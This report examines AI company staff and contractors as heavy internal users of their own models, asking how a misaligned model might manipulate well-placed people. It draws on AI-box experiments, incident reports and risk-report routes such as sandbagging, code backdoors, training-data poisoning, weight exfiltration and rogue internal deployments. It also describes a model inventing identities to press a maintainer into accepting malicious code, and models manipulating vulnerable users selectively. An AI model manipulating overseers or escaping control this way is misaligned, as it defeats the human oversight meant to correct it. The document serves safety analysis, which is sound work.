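# AI company staff as users of their own models: exposure, access and the risk of AI influence

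## Who are an AI company's internal users, and why consider them separately?

Staff at AI companies use the models their companies build, often before the public can. A researcher might spend all day working with an unreleased model that drafts her code, summarises her experiments and recommends what to run next. She may also have permission to change the data and scoring rules used to train the model's successor. If the model shifts her judgement, whether with a good argument or a misleading one, the effect can carry into the next model and reach everyone who uses it.

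Much of the research on AI persuasion concerns the public, especially voters. A smaller, newer body of work concerns people like this researcher, and whether her position would make her an unusually important target if a model ever gained power by influencing people. She might also be one of the harder people to misuse, since her employer knows who she is and she understands what kind of system she is talking to.

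### Who counts, and what they can do

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past development and in practical use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, use a slightly wider definition that also covers a publicly released model when staff run it with more capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than customers get. The wider definition suits the question of influence better, because an engineer who talks to an unfiltered version of a released model is in much the same position as one who tests an unreleased model.

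An internal user is anyone who uses an AI company's models from inside the company, whether as an employee, a contractor or an outside assessor with employee-like access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes access that may extend to the whole company, to selected teams or only to a few leaders, and notes that it can include contractors and outside testers. The term therefore covers both a recruiter who has a model polish job adverts and an engineer who can copy the model.

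Those two differ in leverage, meaning how much a person's action or decision can change what happens to a model or to the world. The clearest example is access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Delaney and colleagues point out that they can also retrain it to remove its safety measures, and the developer cannot stop them. Most leverage is more routine, such as approving a code change, widening a model's permissions, or deciding that an ambiguous test result counts as a pass. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, sort such decisions by whether they affect how people develop, contain, oversee or govern AI. Leverage does not follow rank, so a junior engineer who can edit training code may have more of it than a vice-president of sales.

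Exposure is how long, how often and on what subjects a person interacts with a model. The subject counts as much as the hours, so a year of grammar corrections probably matters less than a week of asking a model which safety tests to trust. Susceptibility is the chance that a model, under a given exposure, moves a given person to do something they would otherwise reject. A person's susceptibility therefore varies with their exposure. Levy and colleagues distinguish persuasion that takes minutes or days from persuasion over weeks or months, where earlier conversations build the trust that a later one relies on. For example, someone who would refuse a model's odd request on the first day might grant it in the eighth month, after the model has been right two hundred times.

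### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is unfair persuasion. It bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or pressuring them.

Suppose the model tells the researcher that one of her safety tests is faulty and points to the line with the bug. She corrects the line, reruns the test, sees the result change and drops the old version. The model has persuaded her, and her work is better for it. Now suppose the test is sound, but the model shows her only the runs in which the test misfired and reminds her that the team is already late. If she then drops the test, the model has manipulated her. A colleague watching from across the room could not tell the two cases apart.

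*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It describes rational persuasion as offering reasons and evidence that must hold up to the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses the person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes awareness, describing manipulation as pursuing a goal without the target's full understanding.

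*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) uses "manipulation" more broadly than Levy and colleagues do. It includes bribery, blackmail and even superficially valid argument, provided that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) uses them to sway employees. Levy and colleagues exclude bribes, threats and sound, unbiased argument. The two papers' estimates and warnings therefore cover different kinds of influence, although they appear to describe the same danger.

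### How a model could do harm through people

A company can justify deploying a model by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given deployment is acceptably safe. A safety case may include an inability argument, which is an argument that the model could not cause a particular harm even if it tried. For instance, if a model fails every hacking task in a demanding set of tests, it probably cannot break into the servers that hold its weights.

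Dassanayake and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap. A model doesn't need to break into a system if it can persuade an employee with access to let it in, so a safety case should deal with that route separately. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recognises the route in its risk report, where the threat model is an AI that could "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" an organisation's systems or decisions.

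The general argument concerns rare people. If a model of ordinary persuasiveness has an enormous number of users, nearly all of them will ignore its bad advice or follow it to no great effect. A few are easy to sway, perhaps because they are desperate, very trusting or already inclined towards what the model proposes. A different few are well placed because they run a laboratory, administer a sensitive network or advise a minister. Most of the easily swayed have little that a power-seeking system could use, and most of the well placed will refuse to help it. The worry is that a large enough population may contain someone who is both. Experiments that measure average effects cannot rule this out, because a model that barely shifts the typical participant might still sway the most suggestible person in ten million.

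A model that pressed every member of staff would probably be exposed, because almost all of them would refuse and some would raise the alarm. In one crude attempt in July 2026, a model undergoing tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invented online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Selective attempts are harder to detect. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving appropriately with others. They add that steering a decision can look just like helping with it, so users may not notice anything to report.

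A better objection is that swaying a person is only one step in influencing a decision. Levy and colleagues list the steps: the person and the model have to discuss the matter, the model has to attempt persuasion, the attempt has to succeed, and the decision has to take effect, which it may not if someone overrules it. Organisations can deliberately add steps. Two-person approval, for example, requires two authorised people to consent to a sensitive action, so swaying one of them is not enough. The protection is weaker if both people take advice from the same model. Influence that reaches several people at once through a shared model is common-cause influence, and it matters more in an AI company than almost anywhere else.

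### How staff differ from the public

Leverage over an AI system is common among an AI company's staff but extremely rare among the general public. Delaney and colleagues note that the employees who use internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluations, model weights and security controls. The argument from rare users therefore no longer requires one person to have two unusual traits. Because staff often have leverage through their jobs, it requires only that some of them be susceptible.

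Staff are also heavily exposed to the model, because they use it for work and much of the conversation is about AI development. They often use newer or less restricted models than the public does. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes public models refuse harmful requests.

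A new model may have had little testing, which is more troubling for the risk of influence than a helpful-only model's missing refusals. Missing refusals don't in themselves make a model more manipulative, and they matter most when the user intends harm. Stix and colleagues observe that developers may discover what an internal model can do, good and bad, by using it. They also suspect that companies have less incentive to fix faults that customers won't see.

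The small number of internal users weighs against the risk of AI influence. A trait that occurs in one person in a million will appear about a hundred times among a hundred million users, but probably not at all in a company of several thousand.

Internal users are also identifiable. A company can vet its staff, limit their access by role, log their activity and question them about it, none of which is easy with anonymous customers. This advantage is partly offset because, according to Kwon and Casper, companies accept weaker safeguards internally in part because the users are known. The usual tools against insider risk, the risk from people or systems trusted with legitimate access, are also an imperfect fit for staff influenced by a model. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes insider risk as an insider misusing authorised access. An employee swayed by a model may show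 no sign of misuse that a vetting officer would recognise and, as Dassanayake and colleagues point out, may be acting entirely in good faith.

Finally, many of these people have learned from their training and daily experience to doubt the model, and some have the job of finding its faults. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt at persuasion might reduce the danger, because a specious argument puts the overseer on guard.

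It is hard to infer from studies of the public how far that doubt protects anyone. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants recruited through crowd-working platforms. They found that the effects of manipulation differed between public policy, finance and health, and between the United Kingdom, the United States and India. If results do not carry over reliably from finance to health, they may not carry over from crowd workers to AI engineers, who could be more or less susceptible.

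Expert estimates vary too widely to fill this gap. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how much a misaligned model, compared with a trustworthy one, would raise the chance that a person makes a decision that weakens human control of AI. The average answers were around 20 to 30 percentage points, but for a single case individual answers ranged from under 5 points to over 30. Researchers who gave low estimates tended to assume that monitoring and other barriers inside the company would work, while those who gave high estimates tended to consider what happens after those barriers have failed. A good part of the disagreement is therefore about the company and its checks, and only the rest is about how easily a person is influenced.

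### The AI-box experiments

The worry that an AI could persuade its gatekeepers is much older than today's models. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued with people who proposed to keep a powerful AI in a "box", meaning sealed hardware with only a text channel to its programmers. He believed an AI smarter than any human would persuade someone to let it out. His opponents could not imagine anything it could say that would persuade them, so he offered to play the AI himself. Another person would play the gatekeeper, the two would type to each other for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper did not let him out.

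Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so in July with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky wrote down a full protocol only after these games. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count as being let out. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games, played after people began to offer stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped playing.

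Three wins in five games is startling if one expected none, but five games are too few to show much, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players' conversations were kept secret because, as Yudkowsky explained in a mailing-list message of 9 July 2002, people who read a transcript would tell themselves that those words would never have worked on them. Secrecy is a reasonable debating tactic, but it prevents outsiders from checking what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would persuade anyone else. The players were also not a random sample, since Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who both advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Even if the five games were a fair sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to about 95%.

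Other people took up the game, with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported victories and rewrote some of the rules. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. In the discussion of that game, one reader remarked that a real gatekeeper could answer that an argument sounded plausible, sleep on it and ask other smart people, which the game does not allow.

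The game is least like a company here. The protocol gives one gatekeeper sole power to release the AI and forbids real consultation with friends, whereas an engineer has colleagues, reviewers and usually a few days to think. In other ways the game makes the gatekeeper's task too easy, because the gatekeeper knows from the start that the other player is trying to get the AI released, and has to resist for only an evening. An engineer may work with a useful model for months without any such warning. Yudkowsky sketched a variant that is closer to a company, with a committee of gatekeepers. The AI can approach any of them in secret, and any of them may report the conversation to the rest, truthfully or not. He said he did not have time to run it and left it to others.

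## How much do staff use their own company's models, and what can they reach?

The most detailed public evidence on exposure seems to be Anthropic's study of its own engineers and researchers. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of them in August 2025, interviewed 53, and analysed 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half used it every day to debug code, and 42% used it every day to understand existing code.

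Respondents were not anonymous, and Anthropic warns that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. About half of them answered open posts in internal chat channels, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. The 59% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the staff as a whole in August 2025. Use today is almost certainly higher, because the best models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old.

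### How much code the models write

Most of the newer figures are about code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of catastrophic risk, gives no exact number but says Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into production, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

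Some of the company's staff have given higher figures. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%" and said he had not made even small edits by hand for over two months. The figures differ mostly because they count different code. Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only production code that it can trace to Claude. The remainder includes code that other software generates automatically, so people type less than a fifth of the total.

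Google says 75% of its code is written by AI, up from 50% in late 2025 and 25% in October 2024, according to TechSpot. OpenAI does not appear to have published an official figure. Small differences between companies probably mean little, since each may count AI-written code differently.

Code share is also a poor measure of exposure to influence. An engineer who hands over a task and comes back two hours later talks to the model less than one who spends the afternoon debugging with it. The transcripts Anthropic analysed show a shift towards handing over tasks. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, while the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. A model that works this way has fewer chances per task to persuade the engineer, but the engineer has more finished work to approve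 without having watched the model do it.

As part of approval, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. Anthropic estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so it is a useful safeguard against ordinary mistakes. It is less effective against faults shared by the model that wrote the code and the model reviewing it. The company also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, which gives hurried engineers a reason to rely on the automated review.

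### Advice, research judgement and private life

A model can influence staff more directly when they ask it for advice, but there is much less data on this use. One employee Anthropic interviewed said 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another said, "I work way more with Claude than with any of my colleagues." But about half of the interviewees reported no change in how their teams worked together.

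The engineers' working habits offered some protection. They tended to delegate work they could easily check and kept most design and strategy for themselves. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some used Claude only on subjects they knew well enough to catch its mistakes.

Others did the opposite. One said of unfamiliar subjects, "I often ask it to be the expert", though a misleading answer would be hardest to spot there. Another compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had once used only for routes they didn't know and now followed even on their daily commute. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use in the six months to August 2025, so people were already handing over some of the work they had tended to keep for themselves.

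Almost half of the security team's Claude Code use (48.9%) went to understanding code, particularly the security implications of different parts of the codebase. The team was using the model to help find weaknesses, which is its own job, but its members are also well qualified to notice a bad answer. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

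Anthropic tested its models' research judgement on real working sessions from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive turn, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The model's idea was judged better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026.

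Those percentages overstate the quality of the models' advice, because Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed the model would therefore do better in the first set and worse in the second, and she would not know at the time which kind of case she was in. The advice is worth asking for, but not worth following out of habit. The test doesn't measure how often researchers take such advice, which would be the most useful number for judging influence.

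Staff still have reason to trust their own judgement. Anthropic later assessed Claude Fable 5.1 as "well below" its human researchers and engineers.

There seem to be no public figures on how often staff at any AI company consult a model about their health, relationships, politics or doubts about their employer. In the questionnaire for the 2025 study, the *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic told respondents that it was "specifically interested in AI use at work". One interviewee mentioned using Claude for career development and for feedback on their leadership skills, which is about as close as the study comes to personal life. The lack of figures is a serious gap if trust built in one kind of conversation carries over to another. For example, an engineer who has learned to check Claude's code may have no routine for checking its opinion of her manager.

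### Which models staff use

According to the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, like the company's other frontier models, "was deployed first within Anthropic, then released externally". Staff used it for research, training, security and safeguards work, sometimes directing it themselves and sometimes letting it run autonomously.

Other models are used only inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called "Model 2". Staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and tasks in which the model acts on its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains but doesn't intend to release.

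Model 2's advantage over the other models depends on the measure. The blogger thezvi (2026) relays in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the company's general capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with wide error bars. He guesses that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work.

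The difference in testing may matter more than the difference in ability. The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that precede a release, though it may still have had some testing. In February, Anthropic had listed an alignment audit, a check for harmful or hidden goals, among the conditions its risk argument depended on. The condition applied to any new model in wide use, inside or outside the company, although a lighter audit could be enough for a model closely related to one that had already passed. Because Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, outsiders may never be able to find faults that its tests missed.

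Fewer people may use helpful-only versions than is often assumed. Anthropic makes one for each production model that it tests. Its staff use these variants to measure dangerous abilities in fields such as biology, to produce training data for safety filters, and to simulate knowledgeable users in automated audits. Evaluators who work with one are usually looking for problems. The company says that it does not generally run them in Claude Code or use them for ordinary advice. If so, most staff seldom work with one for long.

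Ordinary internal models may also run without the safeguards that public versions have. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing in which Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said that companies had often not deployed safeguards internally. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged this for specific tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards, and Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

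Those were tests, in which engineers may switch filters off to see what a model can do, so they are weak evidence about employees' everyday use. Filters against cyberattacks or biological weapons also wouldn't stop a model from giving slanted advice. A lack of monitoring is more worrying, because conversation records are one of the few ways to discover that a model has been giving many people the same slanted advice.

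### The contractors

Internal users include contractors as well as employees. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked.

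Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had written in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

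For influence, the number of people matters more than the filters. Anthropic's employees may number in the thousands, but the contractors numbered in the tens of thousands and averaged about 2,700 exchanges each with the models. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted them, often with weak screening. The description of internal users as a small group the company knows well fits employees much better than contractors. Anthropic had overlooked the contractors, and now admits that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

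A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key could be used to access Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody obtained model weights or customer data.

### Who can change what

Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the sabotage risk from its models to come from their use inside the company. Models get their most powerful tools and permissions there first, and interference there could do the most to alter later AI development. Most public detail on employees' leverage concerns Anthropic, and its documents describe controls better than jobs, so part of this account has to be inference.

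Copying model weights would have the most immediate consequences, and one person shouldn't be able to do it. Anthropic's page tracking its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, includes a 2024 plan to end standing access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, employees who need the weights must give a reason, use a hardware security device and get approval for temporary access. Researchers are meant to have tools that let them work without touching the weights directly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, reports that by August 2026 Anthropic listed ten controls on weights, including two-party approval and limits on how fast data can leave its network. The company redacted its caveats on six of the ten. The 2024 plan doesn't state how many people can request access, which would help a great deal in judging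 the risk.

Anthropic acknowledges that these controls have a limit. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard for these models must stop. According to rud.is, it repeated the exclusion in August 2026 and added that no frontier developer yet meets the higher standard. An employee swayed by a model need not start out as a sophisticated insider, but advice from a very capable model might bring an ordinary employee fairly close to being one.

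Infrastructure engineers manage the clusters of chips used to train and run models. Under the 2024 plan, the security team reviews changes to infrastructure, so a lasting change should need a second person. Individual engineers have more discretion over day-to-day repairs. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and Claude found and confirmed the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days. This was sensible, but it shows how much access one engineer under pressure can give a model. Giving a model access to a live cluster is a use of leverage even if no code changes.

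People who choose training data have a less visible kind of power. A researcher can often select examples, write a filter or adjust a scoring rule alone, and the effect may show up only months later in a new model's behaviour. Anthropic's checks were partial in February, when it ran automatic filters over much but not all of its training data and staff inspected samples by hand. The Next Web reports that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training failed repeatedly and that some test material got in. If unintended errors can pass these checks, a deliberate choice that looks reasonable probably can too.

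Contractors who rate answers also have a little of this power. One rater among 50,000 has almost no effect, but if thousands of them liked the same ingratiating habit, training could reinforce it without any of them making a decision that a reviewer would notice.

Evaluators decide which tests to run and how to interpret ambiguous results. They have gained discretion as models have become too capable for the tests to measure well. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". By August, its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. A single evaluator can choose how to present a result, though a formal finding presumably needs others to agree.

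Staff who only use the models also help evaluate them, because companies ask them how good the models are. In a poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In August the company judged that AI had made its research as a whole significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Both estimates may be right, because individual output and company progress are different quantities. Staff impressions are still weak evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends that Anthropic change the framing of its internal surveys, enlarge the sample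 and offer finer response options. A model that users find likeable, or that merely makes them feel productive, could distort this evidence even if nobody intends to mislead.

A safety researcher can abandon a line of work or accept a convenient explanation for an odd result without asking anyone, but misleading the whole company is harder. Anthropic says it tries not to rely too heavily on any one experiment, and that it investigates a finding from more angles as more comes to depend on it. It also expects researchers to catch many clumsy attempts at sabotage, because they can usually see what the model is doing as they work with it. It is less confident in monitoring when a model suggests hypotheses or interprets results. In that work, a model would influence researchers mostly through conversation, and a mistake would leave no faulty code for a colleague to find.

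Release and risk decisions involve more people. The decision in August to raise Anthropic's misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" was, in Claude's words, "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic had given a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model noted its own conflict of interest, found the section largely faithful and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published and called fair. The exercise was open and apparently useful. It also shows that Anthropic now consults its models about model governance, which figures on coding don't measure.

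Executives can probably do a lot alone, such as bringing a deadline forward, moving people off a project or pressing for wider internal use. Each of these choices affects how much time everyone else has to check the work. Board members normally act together and depend on what others tell them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings. It had not requested a review of the August report. Exposure among people at this level is largely unknown. The 2025 study covered engineers and researchers and has no separate figures for executives, board members or the staff who draft their briefings.

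### Eight routes to catastrophe

Anthropic's risk reports list eight routes by which a misaligned model's actions could help bring about a catastrophe. The August report keeps the February list, with slightly different names. In February, Anthropic also estimated how often a model would have to misbehave on each route and how complex its actions would need to be. It mentions social engineering of staff, meaning attempts to manipulate them, as a contributing factor in the second and third routes. The other entries in the last column are inferences from Anthropic's descriptions. "Sandbagging" means deliberately doing a task badly, and a "backdoor" is a hidden weakness that lets someone in later.

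| Route | Frequency and complexity of the harmful actions | Role of staff decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Widespread sandbagging on safety research | High frequency, low complexity | Direct: researchers accept poor work or false conclusions |
| 2. Targeted undermining of safety research | Low frequency, high complexity | Direct: researchers trust a spoiled result or a soothing explanation |
| 3. Backdoors in code that help later models | Low frequency, high complexity | Direct: engineers approve the code |
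| 4. Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate frequency, moderate complexity | Partial: staff inspect samples, but much of the data passes without individual review |
| 5. Copying its own weights out and running independently | Low frequency, high complexity | Possible: a person with access could help, though the description does not require one |
| 6. Running unauthorised copies inside the company for a long period | Moderate frequency, high complexity | Mostly protective: staff may notice |
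| 7. Undermining research at other AI developers | Varied | Direct, but the staff belong to another company |
| 8. Undermining decisions in major governments | High frequency, moderate complexity | Officials and their advisers decide |

On the first three routes, the judgement of the company's own staff is central, and all three concern either safety research or the security of code. The weights, which receive the heaviest protection, feature mainly in the fifth route, where Anthropic thought in February that a model which got out would still have limited means of doing catastrophic harm. (It was writing about Opus 4.6, and thezvi doubts that the same reassurance holds for Model 2.)

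The sixth route has had some outside scrutiny. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information, including how the companies used those models internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, which is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

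That finding weakens the case for treating persuasion as the main danger, since a model that can start such a deployment unaided doesn't need to persuade anyone. Keeping one running is harder, in large part because staff might notice it. Computing power is scarce and expensive, and Anthropic notes that many of its employees do work that could lead them to spot chips running something they shouldn't. Its safety argument relies partly on many staff being able to see how its models behave. The company would regard that argument as open to doubt if a new model were put into use where one of the eight routes clearly applied and fewer than 25 technical staff had a meaningful view of its behaviour.

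## How does internal use change the arithmetic of rare susceptible users?

The worry about rare users is that someone may be both easily swayed and well placed. A short formula shows how susceptibility and leverage combine:

expected harm = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + … + s_N L_N

Each term represents one user, where s is the user's susceptibility and L is their leverage, measured as the harm that would follow if the model swayed them. A customer who believes everything a model tells him adds almost nothing to the total if his L is close to zero, and a head of security with a very large L adds little if her s is tiny.

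A simpler version sorts people into those who are well placed to do serious harm and those who aren't. Suppose N people use a model, M of them are well placed, and a well-placed person is as likely to be susceptible as anyone else. The expected number of well-placed people whom the model sways is then

N × (M/N) × s = M × s

The total number of users doesn't affect the answer, which would stay the same even if a company gained a hundred million customers with no leverage. Most of the roughly 50,000 contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms also make little difference, because they add very little to M even though they greatly increase the number of internal users.

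### An illustrative comparison

The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real company. They assume that the model tries to sway every well-placed person and that each responds independently, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^M.

| | General public | Company, same susceptibility | Company, heavy exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share well placed | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
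| Well-placed people (M) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Susceptibility (s) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected number swayed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | about 10% | about 10% | about 86% |

If staff and the public are equally susceptible, 5,000 staff carry as much of this risk as a billion members of the public. If heavy exposure makes staff twenty times as susceptible, the company probably has at least one susceptible employee, where otherwise it would probably have none. But if training and a habit of doubting the model cut staff susceptibility to 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one success falls to about 1%, a tenth of the chance for the public.

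Low success rates can therefore be less reassuring than they look. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that an acceptable test result could be, for example, 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each manipulation task. That is a strict limit for one person, but if the model's true success rate against staff were just under 0.1%, then among 1,000 well-placed people it would sway about one on average and have a 63% chance of swaying at least one.

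Well-placed people also differ in how much leverage they have, which the simple version ignores. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an opinion post, argues that the leaders of AI companies would be obvious targets, because their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion people. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and its chief executive has as much leverage as all of them combined. If everyone were equally susceptible, the chief executive would account for half the expected harm, but an average across the staff would reveal very little about that one person.

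Susceptibility and leverage may also go together. Imagine that a model could sway exactly five of the company's 5,000 staff. If those five are scattered at random, one of them will be well placed on average. If they all work on training code, the number is five, and if they all work in catering it is zero. In the full formula, this appears as a covariance:

expected harm = N × (average s × average L + covariance of s and L)

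The covariance could be positive, because people who work on training and evaluation probably talk to the model most, or negative, because they also know the most about how it fails.

### Why repeated exposure doesn't simply add up

Simple compounding can mislead as a way to estimate the effect of heavy exposure. If a model has a chance q of swaying someone in one conversation, compounding puts the chance of at least one success in t conversations at 1 − (1 − q)^t. If q is 1 in 10,000 and an engineer has 20 conversations each working day, or about 5,000 a year, the formula gives 39%. That would mean a model could sway about four in ten of its heaviest users within a year.

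That result depends on everyone having the same q and on conversations being independent. Suppose instead that 99% of people would never give way, and that each of the rest has a 1% chance of giving way per conversation. The average chance in one conversation is still 1 in 10,000, so the two cases would look the same in an experiment with one conversation per person. Over many conversations, however, the share of people who have given way at least once approaches 100% in the first case but can't exceed 1% in the second.

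| Conversations | Swayed if everyone has the same chance | Swayed if only 1% are susceptible at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 1.0% |

Both versions pass 1 in 500 after just over 20 conversations, which is not an extreme amount of exposure, but this assumes that the model tries in every conversation.

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with vaccines. *Incorporating vaccine effects into epidemiological models* (Middleton, Eales and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "all-or-nothing" vaccines, which protect some recipients completely and the rest not at all, from "leaky" ones, which lower every recipient's risk at each exposure. With a leaky vaccine, anyone who is exposed often enough will eventually catch the disease. The paper also describes mixtures, in which protection varies from person to person. Resistance to persuasion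 is probably a mixture too.

*From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) explains that the most susceptible people catch a disease early, so those still uninfected look increasingly resistant even though no individual has become more resistant. Similarly, if a model swayed a company's most suggestible staff in the first few months, later incidents would become rarer, and managers might mistakenly credit a training course.

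Phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, allow a rough check on real employees. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company who each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Staff clicked on 5.67% of the emails. Compounding that rate over eight emails predicts that 37% of staff would click at least once and 7% at least twice. The actual figures were 32% and about 10%.

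Some employees were more prone to click than others, but there was no sign of a small susceptible group among people who never clicked. Part of the difference arose because only some employees saw warnings on the emails. Helping a model escape its controls is also a much bigger step than clicking a link in a hurry, and a hard limit on the share of employees who would ever do it seems more likely.

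What a company should do depends on how susceptibility is distributed among its staff. If only 1% are susceptible, finding them would remove most of the risk, provided the screening is accurate enough. If everyone is slightly susceptible, screening won't help much, and it makes more sense to limit exposure on sensitive decisions.

### What a report is worth

The 86% figure assumes that a model can approach 1,000 people without consequence when 998 of them refuse. But staff who refuse can also report the attempt, which greatly lowers the chance of success. Suppose the model approaches people one at a time, each refuser reports it with probability r, and the first report ends the attempt. In a large group, the chance that the model sways someone before anyone reports it is roughly s/(s + r).

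In the phishing study, staff reported about 9% of the simulated emails. With r at 9% and s at 1 in 500, the chance of success falls from 86% to about 2%. This is the best numerical case for regarding staff as a safeguard, and it holds even if they aren't especially hard to persuade, as long as a modest share of them speak up.

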